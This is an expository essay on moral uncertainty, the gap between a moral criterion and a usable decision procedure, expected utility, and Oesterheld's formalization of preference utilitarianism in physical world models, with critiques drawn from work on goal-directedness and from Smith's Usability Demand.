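# Moral uncertainty and the gap between a formal ethical criterion and its practical use

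## What a moral criterion states and what a decision requires

A moral criterion states what makes an act right, or what makes one outcome better than another. Many criteria are loose, such as "treat people fairly". A formal criterion is exact and usually mathematical. Act utilitarianism, the best-known source of formal criteria, holds that an act is right if and only if no alternative open to the agent would bring about more good. A utilitarian who adds a precise measure of good can write the whole view as a formula.

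An agent who has the formula may still not know what to do, because she may not know the effects of her options, may find the calculation too long, or may doubt that the formula is correct. Philosophers use the term *moral uncertainty* for doubt about which basic moral theory is true. Catholic theologians argued over how to act under it in the seventeenth century, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, the subject has drawn sustained attention again since about 2000. Ignorance of consequences is an older and more familiar problem, and most of the basic distinctions come from work on it.

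### Criteria and procedures

In the 1960s, critics commonly complained that nobody could live by act utilitarianism. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that they had conflated two things a moral theory might offer. One is an account of right-making characteristics, the features that make right acts right. Philosophers now usually call this account a criterion of rightness. The other is a decision procedure, a method an agent can follow to reach a choice.

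The paper, which came out in Polish as *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (1973), presents several versions of the complaint, some stronger than others. The mild version is that calculating takes time, so someone who stops to compare rescuing a drowning man with not rescuing him has in effect chosen not to. The severe version is that calculating leads to a regress. Suppose an agent can do A or B, and sets out to calculate which has the better consequences. Calculating is itself an act, C, which she could do or not do, so she has to ask which of A, B and C is best. Working that out is a further act, D, and so on without end. Utilitarians usually answered with rules of thumb such as "keep your promises". Their critics pointed out that the agent still has to decide whether to follow the rule in each case, and if she deliberates about that, the regress returns.

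Bales is willing to suppose all this. Estimating and comparing probable consequences would then be a poor way to find right acts, but the right acts could still be the ones with the best consequences. His model is Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates rejects a list of pious acts and asks for the feature that makes them pious. An answer to Socrates need not help anyone identify a pious act in practice. Bales also borrows an example from Richard Brandt, in which a Frenchman in wartime England wonders whether to heat his room above the 50°F that the government has asked people to observe. If act utilitarianism is true, the correct answer is to heat the room if and only if no alternative would do more good, but he can fairly complain that he still doesn't know whether to turn on the gas.

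Askell (2017), in *Act utilitarianism*, gives a more everyday example. A shooter whose gun has a misaligned sight is more likely to hit the target by aiming two feet to the right of it. Askell also invents a theory on which an act can be right only if it does not result from deliberation about what is right. Anyone who consults that theory before acting fails to meet it, but the theory is still consistent. Whether a correct criterion must also be usable is a separate dispute. Bales needs only the claim that being unusable is a different fault from being false.

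### Jill's three drugs

The standard example of choice under uncertainty comes from a 1991 paper by Frank Jackson, though the same structure goes back to Donald Regan in 1980, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. Jill, a physician, must decide how she should treat her patient John, who has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A is very likely to relieve the complaint without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

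If B is the cure, Jill ought to prescribe B in the objective, or fact-relative, sense of "ought", since a well-meaning and fully informed doctor would. But nearly everyone also thinks that she ought to prescribe A, and would blame her for prescribing B even if it cured John.

Jill knows that A is objectively wrong, because one of the other drugs would do better. So the rule "do whatever is most likely to be objectively right" gives her the wrong answer about how to act under uncertainty. If the chances are even, B and C each have a 50 percent chance of being the objectively right choice and A has none, so the rule favors B or C over A.

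An "ought" that takes account of uncertainty can depend on what Jill believes or on what her evidence supports. The subjective, or belief-relative, "ought" goes by her credences, which are her degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. The prospective, or evidence-relative, "ought" goes by how likely each possibility is on her evidence. Usually the two agree. Suppose, though, that Jill has a groundless hunch, strong enough to make her all but certain, that B is the cure. By her credences she ought to prescribe B, and by her evidence she ought to prescribe A. (The labels vary between authors. Zimmerman (2008), in *Living with Uncertainty*, uses "Subjective View" for the cruder thesis that one ought to do whatever one believes to be best. In Jackson's story Jill has no such belief about any of the drugs.)

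Some philosophers hold that only one of these is the real moral "ought", and others see no need to choose. Zimmerman used to think that ignorance affects only how we should judge people, never what they ought to do, but Jackson's case changed his mind. Some of his friends still insist that Jill ought to give John the curative drug, whichever it is. Zimmerman argues that they don't really believe this, because in her position they would give him the safe drug without hesitation. That is a good argument against anyone who has not considered the matter, but a determined objectivist can reply that prescribing the safe drug is wrong, even though it is the sensible thing to do when one cannot identify the right act.

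Doing without a second "ought" altogether is harder. Smith (2010), in *Subjective Rightness*, compares two security guards in a skyscraper that an airplane has just hit. Each has a moral code that tells him to save the people inside. Tom mistakenly believes that the stairs are the only safe way out, but he can still follow his code. Pete thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the elevators will fail on the way down and a 50 percent chance that people on the stairs will not get out in time. A code that says only "save them" doesn't tell Pete which route to choose, because neither is sure to save anyone. The stairs are plainly the better choice, with a 50 percent chance of success against 20 percent for the elevators, but he needs a further principle to reach that conclusion. Smith adds that the difficulty also arises outside consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their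 results. An agent following a rule against killing the innocent is just as stuck when she cannot tell who is innocent.

The objective "ought" also raises a difficulty, because it depends on comparing what each option would lead to, and Jill will take only one. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, challenges objective consequentialism for presupposing that there are facts about what the untaken options would have led to.

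### Weighing outcomes by their probability

Expected utility theory is the orthodox account of how to choose under uncertainty. Give every possible outcome O a number U(O), its utility, which is higher the more reason there is to bring that outcome about. Write P(O | X) for the probability of O if the agent chooses option X. The expected utility of X is then

EU(X) = Σ P(O | X) × U(O), summed over all possible outcomes O,

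and the agent ought to choose an option for which this sum is highest. For Jill, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets a full cure at 100, a partial cure at 90 and death at −100, and treats B and C as equally likely to be the cure.

| Option | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 90 | 90 | 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 90 = 90 |
| Drug B | 100 | −100 | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0 |
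| Drug C | −100 | 100 | 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 100 = 0 |

So Jill ought to prescribe A, as almost everyone thought. But the formula gives no extra weight to safety. Let p be the probability that B is the cure. Then B scores 100p − 100(1 − p), or 200p − 100, which exceeds A's score of 90 once p is above 0.95. On these numbers, Jill should accept nearly a one-in-twenty chance of killing John to turn a partial cure of a skin complaint into a full one. Hardly anyone would agree, which shows that the numbers are only illustrative and that death should score much lower. If death scores −100,000, p has to exceed about 0.9999.

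"Utility" here measures the strength of the reasons for choosing an outcome, whatever those reasons are, and is not directly connected to utilitarianism. The usual foundations of expected utility theory derive utilities from conditions on which choices are permissible. One such condition is that an option one may choose from a larger set remains permissible when some of the others are removed. If the conditions hold, mathematicians can prove that there is some assignment of utilities on which the permissible options are exactly those with the highest expected utility. This does not imply that utility rises in proportion to goodness. A utilitarian could consistently hold that an outcome with twice the total welfare has less than twice the utility, which would make her cautious about gambling with welfare.

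### What the formula has to be given

Jill can use the expected utility formula as a procedure because her case is so simple. In general it is only a criterion. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, insists that a procedure has to be a series of steps one can take, and writes one out:

1. List the alternatives.
2. List all the possible outcomes of the first alternative.
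3. Write down the value of each outcome.
4. Write down the probability of each outcome, given that alternative.
5. Multiply each value by its probability.
6. Add up the products.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every other alternative.
8. Identify the alternatives with the highest total.
9. Perform one of them.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 require a world model, which describes what exists, how it behaves and how likely each possibility is. Step 3 requires a measure of value, and steps 5 to 8 require enough computation to combine the two. Jackson stipulates the world model in his story, the encyclopedia's numbers supply the values, and the arithmetic fits on one line. Any of the three requirements can be missing while the others are met.

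Jill's world model may be too imprecise to show which drug has the higher expected utility, even if she knows exactly how good each outcome is and can easily do the arithmetic. If the values are still 100, 90 and −100, but her evidence shows only that the probability that B is the cure lies between 0.9 and 0.99, then the expected utility of B is between 80 and 98, and that of A is 90. Real cases are far harder. Feldman found at least 24,000 drugs available for prescription in the United States, any of which a real Jill could prescribe in various doses. Each prescription has thousands of possible outcomes, perhaps infinitely many, because Feldman counts each total way the world might be afterwards as an outcome.

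Suppose Jill knows every probability but can only rank the outcomes, with a full cure best, a partial cure second and death worst. The values 100, 90 and −100 fit that ranking, but so do 100, −90 and −100. Drug A has the higher expected utility under the first set (90 against 0) and the lower under the second (−90 against 0). MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, call a theory ordinal if it supplies only a ranking. Calculating expected utility requires at least what they call an interval scale, which also gives the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes. Feldman doubts that anyone has such a scale for whole futures. In one future he describes, Jill prescribes aspirin, the patient feels so much better that he and his wife conceive a child, and the child grows up to be as bad as Hitler. Even with a complete description of that future, Jill could not name the number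 that her evidence supports as its value.

Finally, suppose Jill has a full table of values and probabilities. Feldman imagines about a thousand outcomes for each of a million alternatives, and remarks that her patient would be dead before she finished evaluating even one alternative. A computer could easily do the billion multiplications, but Jill may also combine drugs. 24,000 drugs form about 288 million pairs and 2.3 trillion triples, and the count grows rapidly as the combinations get larger, so no machine will get through the list unless the problem has some structure that allows shortcuts. There is still a right answer in this case, even though Jill cannot reach it, whereas the formula gives no answer at all if she has only a ranking of outcomes.

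### Doubt about facts and doubt about morality

Jill's uncertainty is empirical because it concerns non-moral facts, in her case what the drugs will do. She is sure that curing John would be good and killing him terrible. MacAskill and colleagues describe Alice, who is in the opposite position. She has £20, which she could spend on a meal at a pleasant restaurant or on four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Even if she knows every relevant fact about what the money would do, she may not know whether she is obliged to give it away, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

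Alice would not know which moral theory to believe even if each theory she takes seriously assigned a numerical value to every option. MacAskill and colleagues use *choiceworthiness* to mean the strength of the reasons a theory gives for an option. Their default proposal is that Alice should maximise expected choiceworthiness, averaging over theories much as Jill averages over outcomes.

Zimmerman builds this kind of doubt into the prospective "ought". On his view, what a person ought to do depends on her evidence about values as well as facts, and either kind of evidence can be incomplete or misleading. He calls the quantity to maximise "expectable value" to distinguish it from ordinary expected value, which reflects only empirical uncertainty. He accepts the uncomfortable implication that a person whose upbringing had badly distorted her evidence about values could be morally obligated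 to commit great evil.

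## Preference utilitarianism written as a formula

The values of 100, 90 and −100 in Jill's case were only illustrations. Preference utilitarianism is a theory about where such values should come from. It holds that an outcome is better the more fully it satisfies the preferences of everyone concerned. In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Oesterheld (2015) tried to state this view exactly, including the question of who or what has preferences, which most authors leave to common sense. The formula takes a complete physical history of a world and returns a total. As Oesterheld intended, it is a criterion, not a decision procedure for human beings.

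### A world without a list of agents

Economists had long since written utilitarianism as a formula. John Harsanyi's version maximises ΣU_n, the sum of the utilities of all agents n. A later version by Gips, from work on machine ethics, multiplies each agent's utility by a weight. Both start from a list of agents and a utility for each. This causes no problem in game theory, where the players are outside the game and their goals are fixed in advance. Oesterheld calls such models dualist, because the physics of the modelled world cannot affect what the agents think or want. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of obstacles to formalizing good reasoning for agents that are part of their environment, describes the traditional picture in much the same way. But real animals are made of the same matter as their surroundings, and their preferences result from processes in their bodies. A formula that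 starts from a list of agents therefore doesn't specify which objects belong on the list or what each of them wants.

Oesterheld's remedy is to start from a cellular automaton, a world in which we can't take agents for granted. A cellular automaton consists of cells, each in one of a finite number of states, and a rule that determines the next state of the whole collection from its current one. In Conway's Game of Life, the best-known example, the cells form a grid and each is either alive or dead. A snapshot of a busy Game of Life shows black and white squares and no obvious individuals. Some writers have proposed that our own universe is a cellular automaton, but the argument doesn't depend on that. The model is useful because it is simple and because our intuitions about people help so little with it.

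The formula requires three definitions. A *space* is any finite set of cells, whether or not they touch. A *structure* assigns a state to each cell in a space, so it is a pattern at a particular place. A *history*, h, is the entire sequence of states the world goes through.

### From a pattern to a goal

Suppose someone found a very odd organism and wanted to know what its goals were. She could put it in different environments and see what it tended to bring about. She shouldn't take an increase in entropy as a sign of a preference, because entropy would increase in nearly every environment with or without the organism. She should also be suspicious of a very contrived goal, even if it fit everything the organism did.

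Oesterheld captures both points with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising the probability of a hypothesis in the light of data. The data are that structure str exists at time i, written str@i. The hypothesis is a utility function u, which assigns a number to every possible history. Then

P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) × P(u) / P(str@i).

P(u) is the prior, the plausibility of u as a goal before anyone looks at the structure. Oesterheld suggests Solomonoff's prior, which gives a function less probability the more symbols a programming language needs to describe it, and so counts against contrived goals. P(str@i | u) is the likelihood, the probability that an approximately rational agent who wanted to maximise u would choose to have this structure at that time. For any u, the likelihoods of all the structures that could fill the space add up to 1, so if nearly all of them serve u equally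 well, as with entropy, each gets only a small share. P(str@i) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all utility functions, and dividing by it makes the resulting probabilities, the posteriors, add up to 1.

The likelihood is defined in terms of someone choosing the structure, although usually nobody did. Oesterheld admits that a purely physical world contains only the structure, with no "true intentions" that a hypothesis could get right or wrong. He therefore treats "u is the goal of this structure" as equivalent to "maximising u was the goal of an entity that chose this structure". The idea comes from Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a thing's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

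The formula must also handle rocks and empty space, which intuitively have no preferences. Oesterheld treats goals as competing hypotheses, exactly one of which holds. He considers but does not adopt the alternative of treating them like diseases, of which a patient may have several or none. His hypotheses include constant utility functions, which assign the same number to every history. A structure with no preferences should then have most of its probability on these constant functions.

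### A toy case

Suppose a space has one cell, which can be on or off, and the cell is on at time i. The only utility functions are u1, u2 and a constant function equal to 0. An agent with the constant function has no reason to choose on over off, so the likelihood of "on" given that function is 0.5.

| Utility function | Prior | Likelihood of "on" | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
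| u1 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.200 | 0.42 |
| u2 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Constant | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.53 |

The products add up to 0.475, and dividing each by that total gives the posteriors. The welfare of the structure is then the sum of all the utility functions, each weighted by its posterior:

U(str@i) = Σ P(u | str@i) × u(h), summed over all utility functions u.

Suppose history A satisfies only u1, so u1 is 1 and u2 is 0, and history B does the reverse. The structure's welfare is 0.42 in A and 0.05 in B, so A is about eight times as good for it. If the cell had been off, the likelihoods would have been 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5. The posteriors of u1 and u2 would then have been about 0.10 and 0.43, so B would have been better for the structure.

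Oesterheld calls this sum an expected utility, and it looks like Jill's, but the probabilities mean something different. Jill was unsure which drug was the cure, but one of them was. There is no further fact about which utility function the cell "really" has, so its welfare is just the weighted sum.

More than half of the cell's weight falls on the constant function, so the cell counts for less than a structure with a definite goal. Larger structures can count for more. Ten cells can form 1,024 patterns, and an agent with no preferences would choose any given one with probability 1/1,024. If the likelihoods under u1 and u2 were still 0.8 and 0.1, the posterior of the constant function would drop to about 0.002. Moral standing becomes a matter of degree, so Oesterheld does not have to define life, sentience or personhood as a yes-or-no property of cells.

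The value of the constant matters, though. A constant of 5 instead of 0 would add about 2.6 to the total wherever the cell is on and about 2.4 wherever it is off. Constant functions drop out of a comparison only if their value is zero or the two histories contain the same structures.

### The sum over everything

The last step is to add up the welfare of every structure at every time:

Total(h) = Σ_i Σ_str@i Σ_u P(u | str@i) × u(h).

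One history is better than another if its total is higher. The sums are infinite and may not converge, so Oesterheld suggests comparing two histories term by term. The formula needs no list of agents because it includes everything and relies on the posteriors to give little or no weight to whatever should not count.

A space is any finite set of cells, so even a 10-by-10 grid contains 2^100 spaces, or about 10^30, at every time step. A creature made of ten cells lies inside 2^90 of these, one for each possible selection of the other 90 cells. If the larger spaces are also assigned the creature's preferences, the formula counts those preferences many times. Whether this happens depends on the priors and likelihoods, and nobody has worked it out.

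### Why u and 2u count differently

A utility function u and its double, 2u, rank all histories in the same order, and an agent with either would make the same choices, even between gambles. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call this kind of ambiguity unproblematic in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, a paper on learning people's goals from their behavior. They are right about a single agent, but the ambiguity matters when utilities are summed across agents. If we add a second structure next to the cell in the toy case, with a weight of 0.30 on u2 and the rest on the constant function, history A totals 0.42 and history B totals 0.35. Replacing u2 with 2u2 raises B's total to 0.70, so B overtakes A even though nobody's preferences have changed.

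Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparison of utility. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1951 that such comparisons were impossible. Caradonna and Raines (2026) write in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* that a broad consensus has since formed that any systematic method of comparison must rely on external value judgments. Oesterheld says that his formula makes the problem more explicit without solving it. He sets it aside, or hopes that deriving everyone's utility function by the same procedure will be fair enough.

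The problem of scale is hard to set aside, because the formula sums over all utility functions, including u, 2u and 10^100 × u. If an agent picks whatever is best, all three lead to the same choices, so their likelihoods are equal and only their prior probabilities can differ. A prior that penalises length makes little difference, because "10^100" takes only a handful of symbols to write. 10^100 × u is therefore only modestly less probable than u but has enormously more weight. Oesterheld mentions in a note that utilities could be confined to the interval from 0 to 1, which would prevent this. But if every function is stretched to fill the interval, someone who barely minds which history comes about counts as much as someone for whom everything is at stake.

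The result can depend heavily on the method. For example, Ann and Ben must choose between X and Y, and both rank Z last.

| Option | Ann | Ben | Sum | Sum with each person rescaled to 0–1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1.33 | 10 |
| Y | 4 | 3 | 7 | 1.40 | 12 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plain sum favors X. Rescaling before summing, which economists call relative utilitarianism, favors Y, and so does the product, known as Nash welfare. Multiplying all of Ben's numbers by five switches the plain sum to Y (19 against 15) but doesn't change which option the other two methods favor. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) makes the same point about games, with an example in which rescaling one player's utility changes a performance measure based on the utilitarian sum but not one based on Nash welfare. The product's weakness is that it depends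 on where zero lies. Adding 10 to each of Ben's original numbers makes X win by 110 to 52.

Caradonna and Raines propose a test for when utilities share a unit. If t extra units of some good raise the utility of everyone in a group by exactly t, whatever else they have, that good can serve as the common unit. They extend the idea from ordinary goods to any family of changes φ_t to the state of society, where t measures how much of the change is made. They call utilities comparable if u(φ_t(x)) = u(x) + t for every individual, in every state x where the change is feasible. This improves on stipulating that the numbers are comparable, but it doesn't settle the choice between X and Y. For preferences that fit expected utility theory, summing utilities, relative utilitarianism and Nash welfare are all sums of comparable utilities that differ only in the unit. Choosing between units takes further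 economic or moral considerations, as Caradonna and Raines acknowledge. They also start from a given set of individuals, which Oesterheld wanted to avoid.

### Why nobody can apply it

Oesterheld describes his formula as "not immediately applicable". No algorithm can calculate Solomonoff's prior exactly, and the sums run over all structures, times and utility functions. The total therefore cannot be calculated even for a simulated cellular automaton in which the state of every cell is known. To apply the formula to the real world, one would first have to translate it from cells into the actual laws of physics, and one would also need information about every particle.

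The formula is also unfinished, because Oesterheld outlines how to choose the prior and the likelihood but does not specify either. The likelihood depends on what a rational agent would choose, and philosophers disagree about that. Causal decision theorists judge an act by what it would bring about, whereas evidential decision theorists judge it by what it would be evidence for. Two people who accept the formula could therefore get different totals for the same history because they disagree about rational choice.

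Judging by how much he writes about it, Oesterheld's main worry as a moral philosopher is that nobody can check the formula for absurd verdicts. People usually test a criterion by applying it to cases. When the numbers for Jill's drugs implied that she should risk John's life to cure a rash, they obviously needed changing. Oesterheld suspects that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the comparison between histories, but he can't find out because he can't compute the totals. He allows that further discussion might lead people to revise or reject the formula.

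We can still reason about what a maximum would look like. niplav (2023), a pseudonymous blogger, argues that if the preferences of possible beings count, preference utilitarianism favors creating whatever most strongly prefers to exist, which might look nothing like a person. This argument applies to Oesterheld's total because it covers every structure that ever comes into existence in a history. A world packed with small patterns whose only goal is for more such patterns to exist could score very well. Restricting each pattern's utility to an interval would not help much, because the high score comes from the number of patterns.

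A much smaller calculation of the same kind is feasible. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, used Bayes' theorem to judge whether a triangle moving around a grid is an agent pursuing a goal or a device that reacts to the cell in front of it. They allowed only four goals, each to reach a balloon of a particular color, and gave the agent and device explanations equal prior probability. Suppose the triangle makes ten moves, each the only best step towards the red balloon. Their formula gives this path a likelihood of 1/11 if red is the goal, while a triangle that picked one of four directions at random would produce it about once in a million tries. They found some paths more agent-like and others more device-like. But they had to assume a clearly identified system, a known grid and a very short list of goals, and Oesterheld set out to do without these assumptions.

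### Believing that one's preferences are satisfied

The formula counts a preference as satisfied if the world is as the agent wants it, even if she never finds out. Some utilitarians think that welfare depends on experience instead. For them, Oesterheld, in *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models* (2018), offers a variant on which an agent is happy to the extent that she believes her preferences are satisfied. It replaces u(h), the utility of the actual history, with the utility one would expect from examining the agent alone:

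H(a@i) = Σ P(u | a@i) × E[u(h) | a], summed over all utility functions u.

In the toy case, suppose history A is the actual one, but the structure's state suggests only a 30 percent chance that u1 is satisfied and a 70 percent chance that u2 is. The structure's welfare is then 0.42 on the original formula and about 0.16 on this one. Oesterheld's own example is Anna, whose main aim in life is to preserve the environment. She has read the statistics, visited the Arctic and talked to experts, and her memories encode what she learned. If those memories indicate that the environment is in bad condition, she counts as unhappy.

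One problem is that E[u(h) | a] reflects everything one could infer from Anna's body, including things she doesn't know. For example, chemical traces in her lungs might be excellent evidence about air quality. People also misuse the information they do have. Bob knows accident statistics that imply he has a 0.01 percent chance of dying in a car crash in the next year, but he thinks he is a better driver than most and puts it at 0.0001 percent, so he is happier than the formula implies. The formula also gives an old belief as much weight as a new one, although the joy of winning the lottery fades. Oesterheld considers counting only recent changes in belief, but then one would have to say which earlier structure was the same person. He also suggests looking at the algorithm an organism implements instead of its whole physical state, but concedes that it is hard to identify that algorithm.

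### Do the structures have these preferences?

Both formulas depend on P(u | str@i), and critics doubt that any such term can locate preferences in physical objects. niplav objects that if behavior alone determines preferences, every physical system has them, and any system in equilibrium has apparently achieved them. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto et al., 2025) gives the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°, which can be described as its goal. The paper concludes that whether a system meaningfully pursues a goal depends on a standard that the observer must supply. Oesterheld's prior and likelihood are such a standard, and he accepts that the prior is ultimately subjective. An engineer can choose whichever standard gives useful predictions, but in a moral criterion the choice determines whose interests prevail, and predictive usefulness is no guide to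 that.

Some of the puzzles in this literature are less serious for Oesterheld than they seem. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) imagine a stone that craves cheese. The stone can't move, so it behaves just as it would if it were doing its best to get cheese. Oesterheld, however, compares the stone with other things that could have been in its place, and anyone who wanted cheese fetched would have put a mouse there. Rajcic and Søgaard also ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) likewise allows that a system may be consistently interpreted as an agent in several ways. This is a problem for a theory that must name one goal, but Oesterheld can divide the weight among the candidates.

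Filan gives a better counterexample in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*. He objects to definitions, including Oesterheld's, on which a system optimises something to the extent that there would be much less of it if the system were absent or did something random. A lid keeps water in a bottle far more reliably than no lid or a loose one, yet it is only a rigid object made by someone who wanted the water to stay in. This challenges a central step in Oesterheld's derivation, which equated the goal of a structure with the goal of an entity that chose it. In the lid's case, only the manufacturer had a goal. On the formula, making a million lids would add a million small preferences for water staying in bottles. Oesterheld could accept that and reply that each preference weighs very little, but he would need to show that.

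Filan's other example is his liver. Without it he would die and earn nothing, but the liver is not trying to increase his bank balance. He thinks a good definition should depend on the algorithm inside a system and not only on its effects. His follow-up, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, describes the opposite problem, real optimisers that fail the test. Suppose a woman works hard for a result that a hidden helper would have brought about anyway. Her presence makes no difference to the result, so a test based on difference-making does not detect her goal. Oesterheld's likelihood has the same problem, since every structure in her place would serve the goal equally well.

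*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), which cites Oesterheld's paper as an attempt to apply preference utilitarianism in a toy setting, notes that expected utility can trivially describe any behavior if utilities apply to whole histories. Oesterheld relies on the prior to give such descriptions little weight, but this may not always work. Consider an irregular pattern of 100 two-state cells, which takes about 100 bits to describe. The goal "let this exact pattern occur" has a likelihood near 1 and a prior of roughly 2^−100, or somewhat less because the rest of the goal must also be described. A constant utility function has a high prior and a likelihood of 2^−100. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives broadly similar results for both, so a meaningless pattern may be assigned, with substantial weight, the goal of being exactly what it is. Every history containing the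 pattern would satisfy that goal.

Standard choice theory models people's attitudes as precise, but Thoma (2026) points out in *The precision fallacy* that they are often fuzzy. Oesterheld's utility functions are precise too, and each ranks every pair of histories, even when a real person has no settled preference between them. People also make systematic mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann treat behavior as the product of a goal and a planner, which turns the goal into action, well or badly. They prove that any goal is compatible with any behavior, given a suitable planner. They argue that preferring simple explanations does not help, because a person's actual goal and planner are about as simple as the opposite goal paired with an opposite planner.

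Oesterheld avoids the reversal by assuming that the chooser is approximately rational. But under that assumption, a chess player who has lost bishops to the same trap for twenty years looks somewhat as if she wants to lose them. To say that she wants to win but is bad at spotting the trap, we have to assume something about how people make mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we cannot get such assumptions from observation alone.

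## Whether a correct criterion must also be usable

Bales held that a criterion can be unusable without being false. Many philosophers disagree, because they think the point of a moral theory is to help people decide what to do. James Hudson, for example, rejected the form of utilitarianism that judges acts by their actual results. He wrote that it does state what one should do, but "in a practically unusable way", since nobody can be confident which act will produce the most utility over the very long run. Smith notes in *Using Moral Principles to Guide Decisions* (2012) that this complaint would also count against ordinary moral rules, because people are often unsure of the facts those rules depend on.

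### The Usability Demand

Smith's Usability Demand requires an acceptable moral theory to be usable. In its full form, which she states in *Moral Decision Guides* (2022), every agent must be able to use the theory for every decision. Her book *Making Morality Work* (2018) examines the demand, and Graham's review of the book (2019) lists the reasons she says people give for it. Some think that usability is part of the concept of morality. Some appeal to justice, since if only some people could use the true theory, not everyone could live a successful moral life. Others think that morality exists to improve society, or to get people to act in whatever pattern the theory itself ranks best, and that it can do neither if people cannot apply it.

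Smith considers three responses to the demand that a correct moral theory be usable. The Austere Response rejects the demand and attributes any failure to apply the theory to the agent's limits. Oesterheld in effect gives this response for his formula, which he never meant as a decision procedure for human beings. The Pragmatic Response replaces the theory with a more usable one. Someone who cannot be sure what her job requires might replace the principle "carry out your job responsibilities" with "do whatever is highly likely to carry them out". The Hybrid Response keeps the original theory as the account of right and wrong, and adds decision guides for people who cannot apply it directly.

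Smith thinks the best response depends on what is wrong with the agent's information. She favors the Austere Response for agents with false beliefs. No plausible theory can guarantee that people who are wrong about the facts will do what it requires, and people can rarely know which guides would best make up for their own errors. An agent with false beliefs can still use her theory to reach a decision, and if she acts wrongly as a result, a principle of excuse can keep her free of blame. An agent who is ignorant or uncertain may be unable to reach a decision using her theory, so Smith prefers the Hybrid Response for her.

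### What it takes to use a principle

This argument relies on a precise sense of "use". On Smith's definition, an agent is able to use a principle P to decide what to do if and only if:

- there is some feature F such that P prescribes acts because they have F;
- she believes of some act A that she could perform it;
- she believes that A would have F if she performed it; and
- if she believed that P prescribes acts with F, and wanted to derive a prescription from P, she would derive a prescription for A.

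Smith calls this the core sense of being able to use a principle. The extended sense also requires the beliefs about A to be true. Suppose Sally knows that her job includes opening a safe, and she knows the combination. She can use the principle "carry out your job responsibilities" in both senses. Polly has the same beliefs, but the combination she remembers is wrong. She can use the principle only in the core sense, because she can use it to decide what to do but won't succeed in doing what it requires.

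Any such definition has to deal with a puzzle that Bales noticed. Someone with no idea what her options would lead to can still derive the prescription "Perform the act that would maximize utility" from act utilitarianism. The prescription is correct but useless to her, because it lacks what Bales called an "immediately helpful description" of the act. In Smith's version of the puzzle, Molly knows that she should carry out her job responsibilities but has no idea what they are. She seems to pass the test, since "carrying out my job responsibilities" would obviously have the required feature.

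Smith's answer depends on the words "could perform" in the definition. Two people at a light switch may both be able to flip it, but only the one who realizes which light it controls knows how to turn on that light. The definition requires the agent to believe that she has this kind of ability, which involves knowing of some basic movement that would bring the act about. Sally knows that moving her fingers in a certain way will open the safe and so do her job. Molly can move her fingers just as well, but she doesn't know of any movement that would count as doing her job, so she cannot get started, and neither can someone who knows only that she should maximize utility.

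The definition also requires full belief. If Sally is only fairly confident that opening the safe is her job, she cannot use the principle. Smith accepts this and its consequence that most people cannot use standard moral principles directly. Graham thinks the definition is wrong on this point. Suppose he knows only that pressing a button has a 50 percent chance of producing more utility than doing nothing and a 50 percent chance of making no difference. He says he can surely use a principle that tells him to maximize actual utility to decide to press the button.

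He can, but the case is easy because pressing the button cannot turn out worse than leaving it alone. Each of Jill's three drugs might turn out worse than one of the others, and a principle about actual results gives her no way to weigh the chance of a full cure against the chance of killing John. Graham's example therefore shows that some uncertain agents can use such a principle, but not that Jill can.

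Smith (2022) describes how Graham, who favors the Austere Response throughout, deals with Jill's case. In his view, killing John would be a far more serious wrong than leaving him partly cured, so a conscientious doctor will not risk it. He treats the "ought" in "Jill ought to prescribe the safe drug" as one of rationality, relative to her goals. The devil could use the same "ought" to conclude that he ought to cause a plague because an earthquake would produce less suffering. Smith replies that Jill morally ought to choose the safe drug even if she has no wish to act morally. Graham later appealed to the goals that Jill ideally should have, but Smith answers that the relevant ideal is then a moral one. Both sides agree that Jill should prescribe the safe drug, whatever we call this "ought", and to reach that answer she needs a principle about risk as well as the principle about results.

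### Feldman's impracticality objection

Utilitarians usually turn to expected utility for a usable principle. Some rewrite the criterion so that right acts are those with the highest expected utility, while others keep the original criterion and add a decision procedure based on expected utility. Feldman argues that neither move answers the complaint that utilitarianism is impractical. To find the act with the best actual results, an agent has to know her alternatives, everything that would follow from each until the end of time, and how good it would be. His nine-step procedure for finding the act with the highest expected utility is "double-daunting", he says, because it covers everything that *might* follow. Asking only for the agent's own opinion of how likely and how good each outcome is doesn't help, because she has never thought about most of them and has no opinion.

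The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart conceded that we often lack exact probabilities. He thought that we would have to use imprecise methods, and that we might sometimes have to toss a penny. Feldman replies that in that case we never needed expected utility, because someone who wants to maximize actual utility can also guess or toss a penny.

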